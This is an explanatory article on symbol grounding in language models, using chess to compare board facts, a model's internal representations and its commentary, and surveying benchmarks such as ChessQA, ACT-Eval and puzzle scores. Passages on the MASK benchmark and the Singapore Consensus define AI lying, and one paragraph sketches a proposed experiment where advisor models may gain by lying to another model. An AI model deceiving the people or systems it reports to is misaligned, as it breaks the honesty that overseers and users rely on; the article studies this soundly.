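# Symbol grounding in language models: do the world, the model's internal state and its statements agree?

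## What should agree when a language model talks about the world?

Symbol grounding is whatever makes a symbol about something outside the system of symbols. It connects the word "horse" to horses, and not only to other words such as "saddle" and "mare". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text and produce fluent sentences about the world. When a model does this, three things can agree or disagree: the facts, the model's internal representation of them, and the sentence it produces. Philosophers have long disagreed about what grounding requires, but researchers can often test whether these three agree in a particular case. Chess is convenient for such tests because a program can check many claims about a position automatically.

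*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can check chess commentary, using the example "Qe4 centralizes the queen and attacks the bishop on b4". Chess players name each square by a letter for its column (a to h) and a number for its row (1 to 8), so "Qe4" means that the queen moves to e4. The first half of the sentence is true because the queen has moved from b1, on the edge, to the middle of the board. The second half is false. A queen attacks along rows, columns and diagonals until it meets a piece. The squares e4 and b4 are on the same row, but the program's list of squares under attack from e4 does not include b4, so a piece must be standing on c4 or d4.

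A fact-checker only needs to know that the sentence about the queen attacking the bishop is false, but anyone who wants to repair the model also needs to know where the error arose. The model may have lost track of the piece in between, so that the queen did attack the bishop on the board as the model represented it. In that case, it needs to get better at following the board. Or it may have had the piece in the right place and still produced the false sentence, for example because chess commentary often describes queens attacking bishops. In that case, the model already has the information but fails to put it into words.

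### Harnad's dictionary

The name "symbol grounding problem" comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he argued against the theory that the mind is a symbol system, which combines tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the resulting strings, but then the meaning is in the people, much as the meaning of a printed book is in its readers. Harnad wanted to know how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

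The central example is someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters they look up leads only to more characters. Harnad considered this task difficult but perhaps not hopeless. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they can draw on a first language, their experience of the world, and guesses about what an ancient people would have written down.

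Harnad thought that a learner with no first language could not learn Chinese this way, and that a purely symbolic mind would be in exactly this position. In a footnote, he extended the claim to all of Chinese literature and anything else that people can write in symbols, which nearly describes what a language model learns from.

Harnad's own solution is to connect words to a learned ability to sort things by how they look, rather than only to other words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra the first time they saw one. Harnad suggested that neural networks might supply that ability. The same paper limits the problem to explaining minds, since an automated dictionary can be useful without its symbols meaning anything to it. The argument over whether the problem also applies to today's language models,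 which are themselves neural networks, came later. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad's original target was only symbolic AI.

### Three pairs

To test for agreement, we need to define a language model's "internal state". A model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token from the lists in the layer below. These numbers, called activations, make up the internal state. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) builds on SmolLM3, a small language model with 36 layers and 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. A language model uses the numbers from its top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and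 repeats the process. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) explains how this procedure is enough to play chess, though imperfectly. The user supplies the record of the game so far, and the model continues the text with a move.

None of these numbers is labelled. To find out whether they encode a given fact, such as whether d4 is occupied, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that fact from the activations.

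We can compare the world state (the facts), the model's internal state and its statement in three pairs. *Accuracy* is the match between the world state and the internal state, and *expression* is the match between the internal state and the statement. *Truth* is the match between the world state and the statement, and it is the only one of the three that can be checked without looking inside the model.

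In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same three-way comparison for everyday facts. They call a model accurate when its belief matches the truth, and they count it as lying when it contradicts its belief in order to make someone accept the contradicting statement. They define a belief as the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions, so the method works on any model, including those whose activations are not public. But this "belief" is itself a statement. If a model's words regularly misreported its internal state, its answers to neutral questions presumably would too, and the benchmark would miss the mismatch. "Expression" is the more cautious word for chess commentary, where a mismatch need not involve any intent to mislead.

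*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws the same distinction between incompetence, where a system makes a false statement it assesses as true, and dishonesty, where it states something it assesses as false. Nobody can test a system's honesty without a way to tell what, if anything, it assesses as true, so the distinction is only as useful as the methods for reading the system's internal state.

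The queen and the bishop can illustrate all the combinations. Suppose a white pawn on d4 blocks the queen on e4 from attacking the bishop on b4.

| | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal state right** (pawn on d4) | "The pawn on d4 shields the bishop from the queen." The model has the position right and describes it correctly. | "The queen attacks the bishop." The model has the pawn in place, but a stock phrase wins out. |
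| **Internal state wrong** (d4 empty) | "The queen does not attack the bishop." On the model's board the queen does attack it; the words are right by luck. | "The queen attacks the bishop." The words correctly describe a board that does not exist. |

The lucky cell at the bottom left matters more than it may seem to. On a yes-or-no question there are only two answers, so an internal state that is wrong and a statement that contradicts it must add up to a true statement. Suppose that the internal state is right with probability $a$, that the statement matches the internal state with probability $e$, and that the two kinds of failure are unrelated. The probability of a true statement is then

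$$t = ae + (1-a)(1-e).$$

If $a$ and $e$ are both 0.9, $t$ is 0.82. A model that always reports its internal state accurately but represents the board correctly only 82% of the time gets the same score, and so does a model that always represents the board correctly but reports it accurately only 82% of the time. The share of true statements therefore can't distinguish these models. Questions with many possible answers are more informative, because two errors rarely cancel. A model that places the bishop on the wrong square internally, and then misreports that square, will seldom give the correct answer, b4.

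A statement can also be true when the internal state contains an error, if the error doesn't affect the claim. If the internal state has the pawn on c4 instead of d4, the pawn still blocks the queen. "The queen does not attack the bishop" is then both true and a correct report of the internal state. The error shows only when someone asks where the pawn is. Accuracy is therefore always about a particular fact, and a model can be accurate about one fact of a position but not another.

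### A proposal from 2022

A chess and deep-learning enthusiast who signs as p.b. proposed using chess to study the world, what a model knows about it and what the model says about it together, in a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong. The introduction to the series, *My agenda for research into transformer capabilities*, treats the relation among the three as a core question. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models.) *Research agenda building a multi modal chess language model* sets out the plan, which is to build a model that takes in a chess position and comments on it in English. Chess engines, the programs that analyse positions, would supply the facts, and researchers could measure truthfulness and symbol grounding "on several levels of complexity".

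The post does not define those levels, but its examples are high-level concepts: king safety, the initiative, and zugzwang, where a player has to move and every move makes things worse. The levels presumably run from where the pieces stand up to concepts like these. "Symbol grounding" also has a looser sense here than Harnad's. A chess engine can test whether the model uses the word "zugzwang" for the right positions, but agreement of this kind does not show that the word means anything to the model.

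The design joined two networks. An encoder, trained to predict moves, results and engine scores, would turn the position into activations, and a decoder that could already write English would turn the activations into commentary. p.b. expected data to be the bottleneck. Existing collections held between 300,000 and a million pairs of positions and comments, and most of the comments were by weak players. p.b. therefore planned to generate simple descriptions automatically and to extract spoken commentary from professional players' videos, using image recognition to recover the board. Bhaskar and colleagues have since built a very similar system, but without the videos.

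In a companion post in *Research agenda*, p.b. (2022) describes training a transformer to predict human moves. The model played several sensible moves and then left a rook where the opponent could take it. An engine can detect such blunders by the drop in its score and sort them by how many moves ahead a player needed to look to avoid them. The introduction also sketches an experiment on deception, in which several models advise another model on its moves and may gain by lying to it.

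One commenter objected that the project sounded like AI capabilities research and seemed more likely to do harm than good. p.b. answered that using known techniques in a toy setting was unlikely to create new capabilities. p.b. did not claim that the project was safety research, and said the main motive was to find out whether human-level AI was five or thirty years away. The posts describe a plan and contain no measurements of the three-way agreement.

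### What chess offers, and what it leaves out

p.b. was not alone in picking chess. Toshniwal et al. (2022), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, proposed it as a way to find out whether language models keep track of a changing situation. Data is plentiful (p.b. put the supply of free positions at roughly 80 billion) and the records are already text. A game might begin "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3": a pawn moves to e4, Black replies with a pawn to e5, and a white knight goes to f3. Capital letters stand for the pieces (K, Q, R, B, and N for the knight), pawns have no letter, "x" marks a capture and "+" a check.

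The world state also fits on one line. Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, lists the board row by row from the top, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. Other fields give the side to move, castling rights and a few more details. In the example above, the queen's row is `1b1PQ3` if the rest of it is empty, which stands for an empty square, the black bishop, another empty square, White's pawn and queen, then three empty squares.

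To find the pawn on d4 in that string, a model has to count, so it can make mistakes before it starts reasoning about chess. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, work out the position after a given move. Its accuracy was 47.4% when the board was a text diagram with one character per square and 3.9% when it was in FEN, although the two contain the same information. The models in the study also kept to the required answer format less often with FEN, so some of the gap may come from writing the answer rather than reading the question. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear. A model's false statement about a position given in FEN may therefore be due more to the notation than to a poor grasp of chess.

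To judge who is winning, researchers use a chess engine, which searches possible continuations and returns a best move and a numerical evaluation. The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn, and by the usual convention a positive number favours White. Despite the unit's name, Stockfish, a leading engine, now ties its scale to results, so an advantage of 1.00, or 100 centipawns, means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. Unlike the location of a pawn, an evaluation is a forecast of how the game should go. Engines are so much stronger than people, though, that researchers commonly treat the result of a deep enough search as the truth.

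Playing strength has a scale of its own, the Elo rating. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent should score on average

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2730 in fast games on the website Lichess and estimate the language model GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, which would mean about 98 points for the grandmaster from 100 games. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, so a Lichess figure does not carry over to tournament chess.

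Even in chess, an engine can't check every claim. Hebbar and colleagues point out that programs can determine legality, attacks and material, but that explanations in terms of plans, coordination or positional ideas do not reduce fully to computation. Checking claims is far harder outside chess, because no line of text lists everything that is true of a city or a marriage, many everyday words are vague, and often nobody knows the facts.

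Chess also leaves out what mattered most to Harnad, the connection between symbols and perception. A language model usually receives the position as symbols, so nothing in the set-up corresponds to seeing a horse. A few lines of code can turn a FEN string into true English sentences about where the pieces stand. The world state, the program's internal state and its statements then agree perfectly, but few people would conclude that the program knows what a bishop is.

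## Which statements about a chess position can a program check?

A program can check the claim "there is a knight on c6" by reading one square, but there is no standard test for "White has the initiative". Claims between these two require more computation, and more decisions about what the words mean, the closer they are to the second.

One opening can supply examples of nearly all of them. In 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, known as the Ruy Lopez, White's knight attacks the pawn on e5, Black's knight defends it, and White's bishop attacks the defender. The board then looks like this, with capital letters for White:

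```
8  r . b q k b n r
7  p p p p . p p p
6  . . n . . . . .
5  . B . . p . . .
4  . . . . P . . .
3  . . . . . N . .
2  P P P P . P P P
1  R N B Q K . . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

### From single squares to short calculations

"There is a black knight on c6" is the simplest kind of claim. The program replays the moves and looks at the square.

A program can check a claim about legal moves, such as "the knight on c6 can go to d4", by listing every move the pieces could make and removing those that would leave the player's own king under attack. Free software can check every claim of this kind. Ecosyste.ms' *python-chess* describes a widely used library that generates and validates moves.

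Attack and defence need a definition before a program can check them. Suppose Black plays 3...d6. The pawn has left d7, so the knight on c6 is now the only piece between White's bishop and Black's king. It is pinned and cannot legally move. It could not recapture on e5, which suggests that it no longer defends the pawn there. But under the rules of chess a pinned piece still attacks squares, because the enemy king may not move onto them. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a benchmark of questions about chess positions, counts a pinned piece as defending and capturing nothing. Taken literally, this rule gives a wrong answer when one bishop pins another along a diagonal, because the pinned bishop can legally capture the one that pins it.

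"The knight on c6 is pinned" is a claim about a named pattern, or motif. A program can test it by following each line along which an enemy bishop, rook or queen moves. If the first two pieces on the line belong to the defender and the second is the king, the first is pinned. After 3.Bb5, the bishop's diagonal runs through the knight on c6 and then the pawn on d7, so the claim is false. After 3...d6, the next piece behind the knight is the king on e8, so the claim is true. A commentator who has seen many games with this opening could easily make the claim one move too early.

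Players also use "pin" more loosely. If the game continues 4.d4 Bg4, Black's bishop attacks the knight on f3, with White's queen behind it on d1. The knight may legally move, but White would lose the queen. This is a relative pin, and the ChessQA detector finds only absolute pins, those against the king. The benchmark's question specifies absolute pins, so its answer key is fair. But a program that checks ordinary commentary has to allow for both senses.

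The definition of a fork has the opposite problem and is too broad. Wen and colleagues count any piece that attacks two or more enemy pieces. After 3...a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6 5.Nxe5, White's knight attacks the pawns on c6 and f7. This is a fork if pawns count as pieces, as they do in the benchmark's rule for skewers. Few players would call it one, since Black protects both pawns and White would lose the knight by taking either.

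The same line shows why a program must search ahead to check some claims. A comment after 3...a6 might read "White wins a pawn by 4.Bxc6 dxc6 5.Nxe5". Every move in it is legal, and White does take a pawn. But Black can answer 5...Qd4, which attacks both the knight on e5 and the pawn on e4. None of the knight's retreats protects e4, so Black regains the pawn, for example after 6.Nf3 Qxe4+.

A ply is a move by one player. If a pawn counts as 1 and a knight or bishop as 3, White's lead in material after each ply of this line is 3, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0. A program would confirm the comment if it stopped after three, four or five plies, but would reject it if it went on to the sixth.

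One good reply by Black refutes the claim "White wins a pawn". To prove the claim, a program has to show that White has an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. With about 30 legal moves a turn, there are $30^6$, or roughly 730 million, sequences of six plies. Engines avoid most of this work by discarding moves that cannot affect the result, but refuting a false claim of this kind is still usually much easier than proving a true one.

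### Who is winning?

With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. For positions with up to seven pieces, databases called endgame tablebases store the exact result, and python-chess can look it up. The Ruy Lopez opening still has all 32 pieces on the board, so an engine has to search as far ahead as it can and estimate the result from there.

Commentators describe advantages in words, so a program needs a threshold to check "White is winning" against an engine's numerical estimate. *ChessQA* labels positions around +200 centipawns "advantageous" for White and those around +400 "winning". *Puzzle Themes*, Lichess' glossary of puzzle categories, uses "advantage" for 200 to 600 centipawns and "crushing" from 600 up. At +400, White is winning by the first convention but has an advantage by the second, so the choice of threshold can change the program's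 verdict.

Whether "White should win this" is true also depends on how strong the players are. Stockfish's scale is based on the results of games the engine plays against itself. Lichess converts evaluations into winning chances using games between people, who throw away leads far more often. The statement can therefore be true for a game between two engines but doubtful for one between two club players.

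### Zugzwang and the initiative

A program can use the position of the pieces to approximate some concepts that engines do not output, such as king safety. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a neural network that imitates human players of different strengths, lists 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can compute from the current board without search. 128 concern control of squares, 17 tactical patterns, 23 positional structure, and four the safety of the king and queen. The concepts give every position a fixed label, which is useful for finding them inside networks, but none covers planning several moves ahead.

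That matters for king safety. In the line above, White can meet 6...Qxe4+ with 7.Qe2, and after 7...Qxe2+ 8.Kxe2 White's king stands in the middle of the board and can no longer castle. A rule that treats an uncastled king as unsafe would flag this position, but the king is in little danger because both queens are gone.

Zugzwang is easier to define, because it compares two values that an engine can estimate. Let $v(p)$ be the engine's evaluation of position $p$ from the point of view of the player to move. Let $p_m$ be the position after move $m$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the same arrangement of pieces with the opponent to move. The value of moving and the value of passing are

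$$M(p) = \max_m\,[-v(p_m)], \qquad P(p) = -v(\bar{p}).$$

The player is in zugzwang if $P(p)$ exceeds $M(p)$ by more than some small margin $\delta$. The minus signs are there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The test makes no sense when the player is in check, since passing would leave the king under attack.

After 3...a6 in the Ruy Lopez, Black's pawn attacks the bishop on b5. If White passed, Black would take the bishop. Moving is better than passing by about the value of a bishop, so White is not in zugzwang.

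One position that passes the test has a white king on f5 and pawn on e4 against a black king on d4 and pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the opponent's. Whichever side has to move must move its king away, and then loses its pawn and the game. With White to move, $M$ is a loss and $P$ is a win. A tablebase can confirm both results because there are only four pieces on the board.

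Even this definition does not capture everything that players call zugzwang. Aron Nimzowitsch's win over Friedrich Sämisch in Copenhagen in 1923 is known as the Immortal Zugzwang Game because every reasonable move by White in the final position loses quickly. Some annotators object that Black also had a winning threat, so passing would not have saved White. Since both values are hopeless for White, whether the position counts as zugzwang depends on $\delta$, and on whether the term means that every move makes things worse or that a pass would make a real difference.

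No comparable test exists for the initiative. Players use the word roughly for the ability to make threats the opponent must answer, but they don't agree on how many threats it takes, how serious they must be or how long they must last. Hebbar and colleagues' checker treats claims about the initiative and "pressure" as subjective or unverifiable.

One could reuse the pass to define the initiative, so that a player has it when the opponent would lose a lot by passing. By that definition, Black takes over the initiative in the Ruy Lopez with 3...a6, because White would lose a bishop by passing. But most players would say that Black has only made White decide what to do with the bishop, and opening manuals usually credit White with the initiative in this opening. The definition could be refined, for instance by requiring threats on several moves in a row, but one could only tell whether a refinement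 was an improvement by comparing it with how players use the word.

### Where an engine stops being an authority

The first limit is search depth. An engine's evaluation of the pawn-winning line depends on whether its search reaches 6...Qxe4+, and some traps are far deeper. *Using Stockfish to automatically find Tactics Puzzles*, a post on the Lichess blog, proposes tracking how the evaluation changes as the engine searches deeper, to tell hidden tactics from a lasting strategic advantage. The post also says it is hard to define what makes a position tactical or strategic.

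Engines can miss zugzwang because of a common shortcut. To save time, many skip parts of the search on the assumption that a player's best move is at least as good as passing. This assumption fails exactly when the player is in zugzwang. Engines usually turn the shortcut off when few pieces remain, but a shallow search that still uses it does not detect zugzwang reliably.

Engines can also disagree with each other, or with their own later versions. This hardly matters when one move is far better than the rest. But after 3.Bb5, Black has several good replies of similar strength, so whether "The best move is 3...a6" is true may depend on the engine and its search depth.

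Puzzle makers deal with this by choosing positions with a wide gap between the best move and the second-best. A script in the forum thread *On Making a Puzzle Creation Algorithm* keeps a position only if the best move leaves the player at least two pawns ahead and the second-best leaves them less than 0.9 pawns ahead. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark of 100 engine-made positions from the research group Epoch AI, also requires a single best move. Epoch AI could not establish afterwards which version of Stockfish had produced the puzzles, but if the gap is wide enough, another version would give the same answers.

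A deeper search does not help with words whose meaning comes from usage. The same forum thread quotes a puzzle site's explanation that it sorts puzzles by theme partly through automation and partly through users' votes. An engine can establish that a sacrifice works, but the people who use the phrase "on the queenside" decide whether it describes the attack that follows.

### What ChessQA measured

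*ChessQA*, published in October 2025, covers most of these levels in one benchmark. It has 50 tasks and 3,500 questions in five categories. Wen and colleagues arranged the categories in the order they think people learn chess.

| Category | Tasks | Questions | Typical question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 11 | 1,100 | List all legal moves | The rules of chess |
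| Motifs | 6 | 600 | List all absolute pins | The rules and a definition of each motif |
| Short Tactics | 24 | 900 | Find the best move in a puzzle | Lichess puzzle solutions |
| Position Judgment | 5 | 500 | Choose the engine's evaluation from five numbers | The deepest Stockfish analysis stored on Lichess |
| Semantic | 4 | 400 | Choose the comment that fits the move | Human comments, filtered by a language model |

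The model receives the position in FEN and may reason at length, but only its final answer is scored, and it must match the key exactly. A model that finds 29 of 30 legal moves gets no credit. In the hardest Structural task, the model applies up to 15 plies to a position and writes out the new FEN. The FEN after 3.Bb5 ends in `3 3` because three plies have passed since the last pawn move or capture and the game is on move three. A model that places every piece correctly but writes `2 3` fails. Exact matching makes scoring objective, but it understates how much of the board a model has right.

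Most differences between engines don't change the answers in Position Judgment. The options are −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 centipawns, and every position's evaluation is within 50 centipawns of one of them. Another engine's evaluation would have to differ by more than 50 centipawns to change any answer.

The Semantic questions have the least reliable answer key. Each shows a move and four comments from a database of annotated games, only one of which was written about that move. A language model, Qwen3-30B, cleaned the comments and removed those unrelated to the position. The three wrong options are real comments about other moves, chosen at random or because they resemble the right one in vocabulary, type of piece or general meaning. Wen and colleagues intend only one option to be true, but their procedure does not check that the other three are false of the position. A remark such as "White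 develops and eyes the centre" fits thousands of moves. The multiple-choice format also leaves out the harder task of checking commentary that a model writes freely.

Wen and colleagues tested 15 models in 23 runs, some with extended reasoning and some without. Only four runs scored above 50%. GPT-5 with reasoning scored highest, at 79.3%, and the other three included DeepSeek V3.1 (56.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (51.8%), also with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43%, and Llama 4 Scout, near the bottom, scored 9%. Reasoning added 14.7 percentage points on average and 35 for GPT-5.

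GPT-5 answered 97% of the Structural questions correctly but only 40% of the Position Judgment questions, where guessing gives 20%. Short Tactics had the lowest average over all runs, 17.4%, but that doesn't show that finding a move is harder than judging a position, because a blind guess is less likely to be right in Short Tactics. It is safer to compare GPT-5's own results across categories. It knew the rules almost perfectly but was not much better than chance at estimating who was ahead.

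Many errors at higher levels start at the lowest one. When Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the question, Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%.

The examples of GPT-5's mistakes support the same conclusion. In one question, GPT-5 had to find skewers, in which a piece attacks a more valuable piece with a less valuable one behind it. It answered that Black's queen on f7 skewers a knight on f6 and a pawn on f4. This answer would have matched the benchmark's rule on the board GPT-5 described in its reasoning, but the knight was actually on g6. The official answer, the knight on g6 with a pawn on h5 behind it, is also questionable. The prompt describes the front piece in a skewer as "forced to move", but the pawn on h5 protects the knight, so Black would lose the queen by taking it.

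GPT-5 also misread the board in another example, which Wen and colleagues present as sound analysis that ends in the wrong move. It recommended capturing White's queen on c3 with a rook from c4. According to the FEN in the question, the piece on c4 is a black pawn, which cannot capture straight ahead, so the move is illegal. In both examples, a wrong claim about where a piece stands leads to a wrong claim about tactics. Neither example establishes what the network represented internally, because GPT-5's written reasoning is itself a series of statements.

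### Results from 2026

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reran the 900 Short Tactics puzzles on newer models. They added the list of pieces and all legal moves to each question, so their scores are not comparable with those from 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct first moves. The last column also includes 500 puzzles sorted by theme instead of difficulty.

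| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | All 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 84 | 54 | 31 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 86 | 70 | 44 | 75.4 |
| C1-4B | 65 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 29 | 15 | 11 | 25.6 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were too close overall to rank, but Gemini was clearly better on the harder puzzles. Tang and colleagues trained C1-4B, a small model, on engine solutions that another language model had put into words. Before this training, it solved almost none of the puzzles. With the pieces and legal moves spelled out, solving the puzzles is mostly calculation, and even the best models failed on more than half of the expert ones.

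Scores on Epoch AI's puzzles, which give the model only the FEN, have since risen. When Epoch AI published them in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 64%, the highest of 55 results. In October Epoch AI released a second version, whose scores are similar to the first version's but not strictly comparable. A low score in the first version did not always mean bad chess, because some Claude models used up their allowance of text without submitting a move. The second version reduced this problem, among other changes.

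Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the others solved between 40% and 50%. Their puzzles were somewhat harder than the full set, since AI models score an average of 5.4 points higher on the full set than on those puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore probably still behind the best two players but ahead of the other three.

All these puzzle scores count only the first move. A model can choose 5...Qd4 because it puts the queen on an active square, without calculating that the move wins back the pawn. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore also use an engine to check every later move in the model's predicted line.

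## How accurate and consistent are language models' descriptions of chess positions?

ChessQA and the puzzle benchmarks score one short answer per question. Commentary is harder to score because its topics are not fixed in advance and one paragraph can contain a dozen claims of different kinds. Hebbar and colleagues designed a method, ACT-Eval, that checks commentary one claim at a time.

### Checking commentary claim by claim

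First, a language model splits the commentary into claims that must each make sense on their own. Suppose a commentator writes that Nxd7 removes a defender, and that after Nh5 White can capture the bishop on g6. The capture is only possible if White has played Nxd7, so the extracted claim must begin "After Nxd7 Nh5". The model then divides each claim into details that a tool can check.

Next, GPT-5.4 acts as the judge, using more than 15 tools that look up a square, list a piece's attackers, play out a sequence of moves or get a Stockfish evaluation. In a longer version of the example about the queen on e4, the commentator adds that the queen prepares to infiltrate along the e-file, the column from e1 to e8. The tools show that this is also false, because a pawn on e5 is in the way. A claim fails if any of its details, or the stated connection between them, is false.

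The judge's instructions are lenient about opinions. A claimed threat passes if the threatened move is legal, even if it would achieve nothing, and a claim that a move is good passes if the engine's evaluation differs only slightly. Claims that no tool can confirm or refute don't count either way.

The last step measures coverage, since a commentator can avoid errors by saying very little. For 125 positions from a textbook and from annotated online studies, Hebbar and colleagues extracted the annotators' main points and had experts review them. The judge counts how many of these points appear in a model's commentary. In one position, Black gives check with the queen on h4, and the white king has to go to g1 to avoid immediate mate. Black's rook then captures a bishop with check, which opens the queen's diagonal to White's undefended queen. Two commentaries on this position passed the fact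 check. One explained the sequence and covered all the expert points. The other called the queen check the strongest move and described a decisive attack, but it never mentioned the rook capture and covered none of the points.

The full test has 325 positions, including 200 in which a program that imitates human players predicts a mistake. Each model received the move played and the position in FEN, and had to explain the move to an intermediate player. Four of the six models also did the task with access to the chess tools.

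| Model | False details, no tools (%) | False details, with tools (%) | Expert points covered, no tools (%) | Expert points covered, with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8 | 7.5 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 13.4 | 45.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 9.2 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7 | 14.4 | 30.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1 | – | 16.0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | – | 13.9 | – |

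Without tools, even the best model got about one in nine checkable details wrong. Some of these errors may come from misreading FEN notation, which small models in particular often do. Tools more than halved GPT-5.4's rate of false details, but the share of its claims that failed as a whole fell only from 46% to 41%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that share stayed at 26%.

Most of the open-weight models' errors involved putting pieces on the wrong squares, naming the wrong attackers or suggesting illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided such errors in the position they were given, but their variations no longer fit the board after several moves. With tools, most of the remaining errors were tactical, such as overlooking a defence or calling a sequence forced when it wasn't.

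Hebbar and colleagues also tested whether the commentary recognised bad moves. They convert an engine evaluation of $c$ centipawns into a winning chance with Lichess' formula:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right).$$

A move that loses 100 centipawns lowers the player's win probability by about 9 percentage points in an equal position, but by only about 1 point if the player was 1,000 centipawns ahead. Hebbar and colleagues call a move bad if it loses more than 20 points and good if it loses no more than 10. They left out the moves in between because people often disagree with the engine about them.

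Of the remaining 265 moves, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only five of those were bad. Picking 39 moves at random would find six bad ones on average. Claude Opus 4.7 criticised 40 moves, of which nine were bad. With tools, GPT-5.4 found all 41, but this mainly shows that it can report an engine's evaluation.

### Who checks the checker?

In GCC-Eval, an earlier method, a language model grades commentary out of 5 and can consult a human comment and engine analysis. It gave 4.9 to a fluent commentary that had errors in two of its three main claims and covered none of the expert points. Hebbar and colleagues ran GCC-Eval and ACT-Eval on 500 commentaries. According to ACT-Eval, at least half of the checkable details were false in 264 of them. GCC-Eval gave 40% of these 264 a relevance score of 4 or more.

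ACT-Eval's judge is also a language model, and was one of the models tested. Its advantage as a judge is that it can use tools. Of the 29 claims that four chess players all confidently marked as wrong, it missed 21% with tools and 48% without them.

The same players each judged 50 claims without seeing ACT-Eval's verdicts. They agreed with 83% to 94% of the judge's rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances, so the true error rates may be higher than those in the table. However, the analysis counts the players' "mostly correct" answers as "incorrect", which makes the players look stricter than they were. The judge also rejected some valid claims because it misread a tool's output. The large differences between models are probably real, but the exact percentages depend on the judge.

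### Does the same position get the same evaluation?

Researchers can also look for errors without knowing the right answer, by showing a model the same position in two forms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate positions in centipawns before and after changes that should leave the evaluation unchanged or only reverse its sign.

Rotating the board by a half-turn doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns, which can only move in one direction. For example, a white king on d2 and rook on d1 against a black king on d5 become a king on e7 and rook on e8 against a king on e4, and White wins both positions in the same way. A left–right mirror image also keeps the value, as long as neither side can still castle. If White can castle, the mirror image moves the king from e1 to d1, and the rules don't allow castling from there. Song and colleagues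 swapped the kingside and queenside castling rights, but the king still can't castle from d1. They also replaced the FEN with a description in prose.

The table shows how far the evaluations moved on average, in centipawns. The last column gives the average difference between the models' evaluations and Stockfish's on ordinary positions.

| Model | Rotation | Mirror | Prose instead of FEN | Distance from Stockfish |
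|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 196 | 62 | 330 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 95 | 36 | 394 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 747 | 261 | 595 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 235 | 121 | 443 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 517 | 476 | 736 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 181 | 48 | 362 |

The mirror results are the easiest to interpret. Even the most consistent model, Kimi K2 Turbo, changed its evaluation by almost a pawn on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its evaluation by more than seven pawns. The results for prose may be inflated, because the study's sample description ends with the verdict that White is slightly better, which a model can copy without evaluating the position.

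Song and colleagues conclude from the rotation results that GPT-5.1 has memorised familiar positions and doesn't grasp the board's geometry, but this doesn't fit the rest of the study very well. The original positions in these tests came from random legal moves, so they weren't familiar either, and GPT-5.1 was among the more consistent models when positions were mirrored. The average may instead exaggerate the problem. Endings without pawns often contain a forced win, and models use very different numbers to mean "White wins". If a model answers 30,000 for one version and 1,000 for the other, it has the right winner both times, but the difference adds 29,000 centipawns to the total. The share of answers that changed from winning to losing would be more informative.

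Two other tests in the study have more serious flaws. One swaps the colours of the pieces. Song and colleagues explain that a position that was good for White should then be equally bad for White. But their main example of a failure is a position in which White can take a queen for free. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored it at +8,500 before the swap and −30,000 after it, so the sign changed correctly and only the size was inconsistent. Their description of the swap also doesn't mention turning the board upside down. Without that step, White's pawns on the second row become black pawns one move from promotion, and the two positions are not equivalent.

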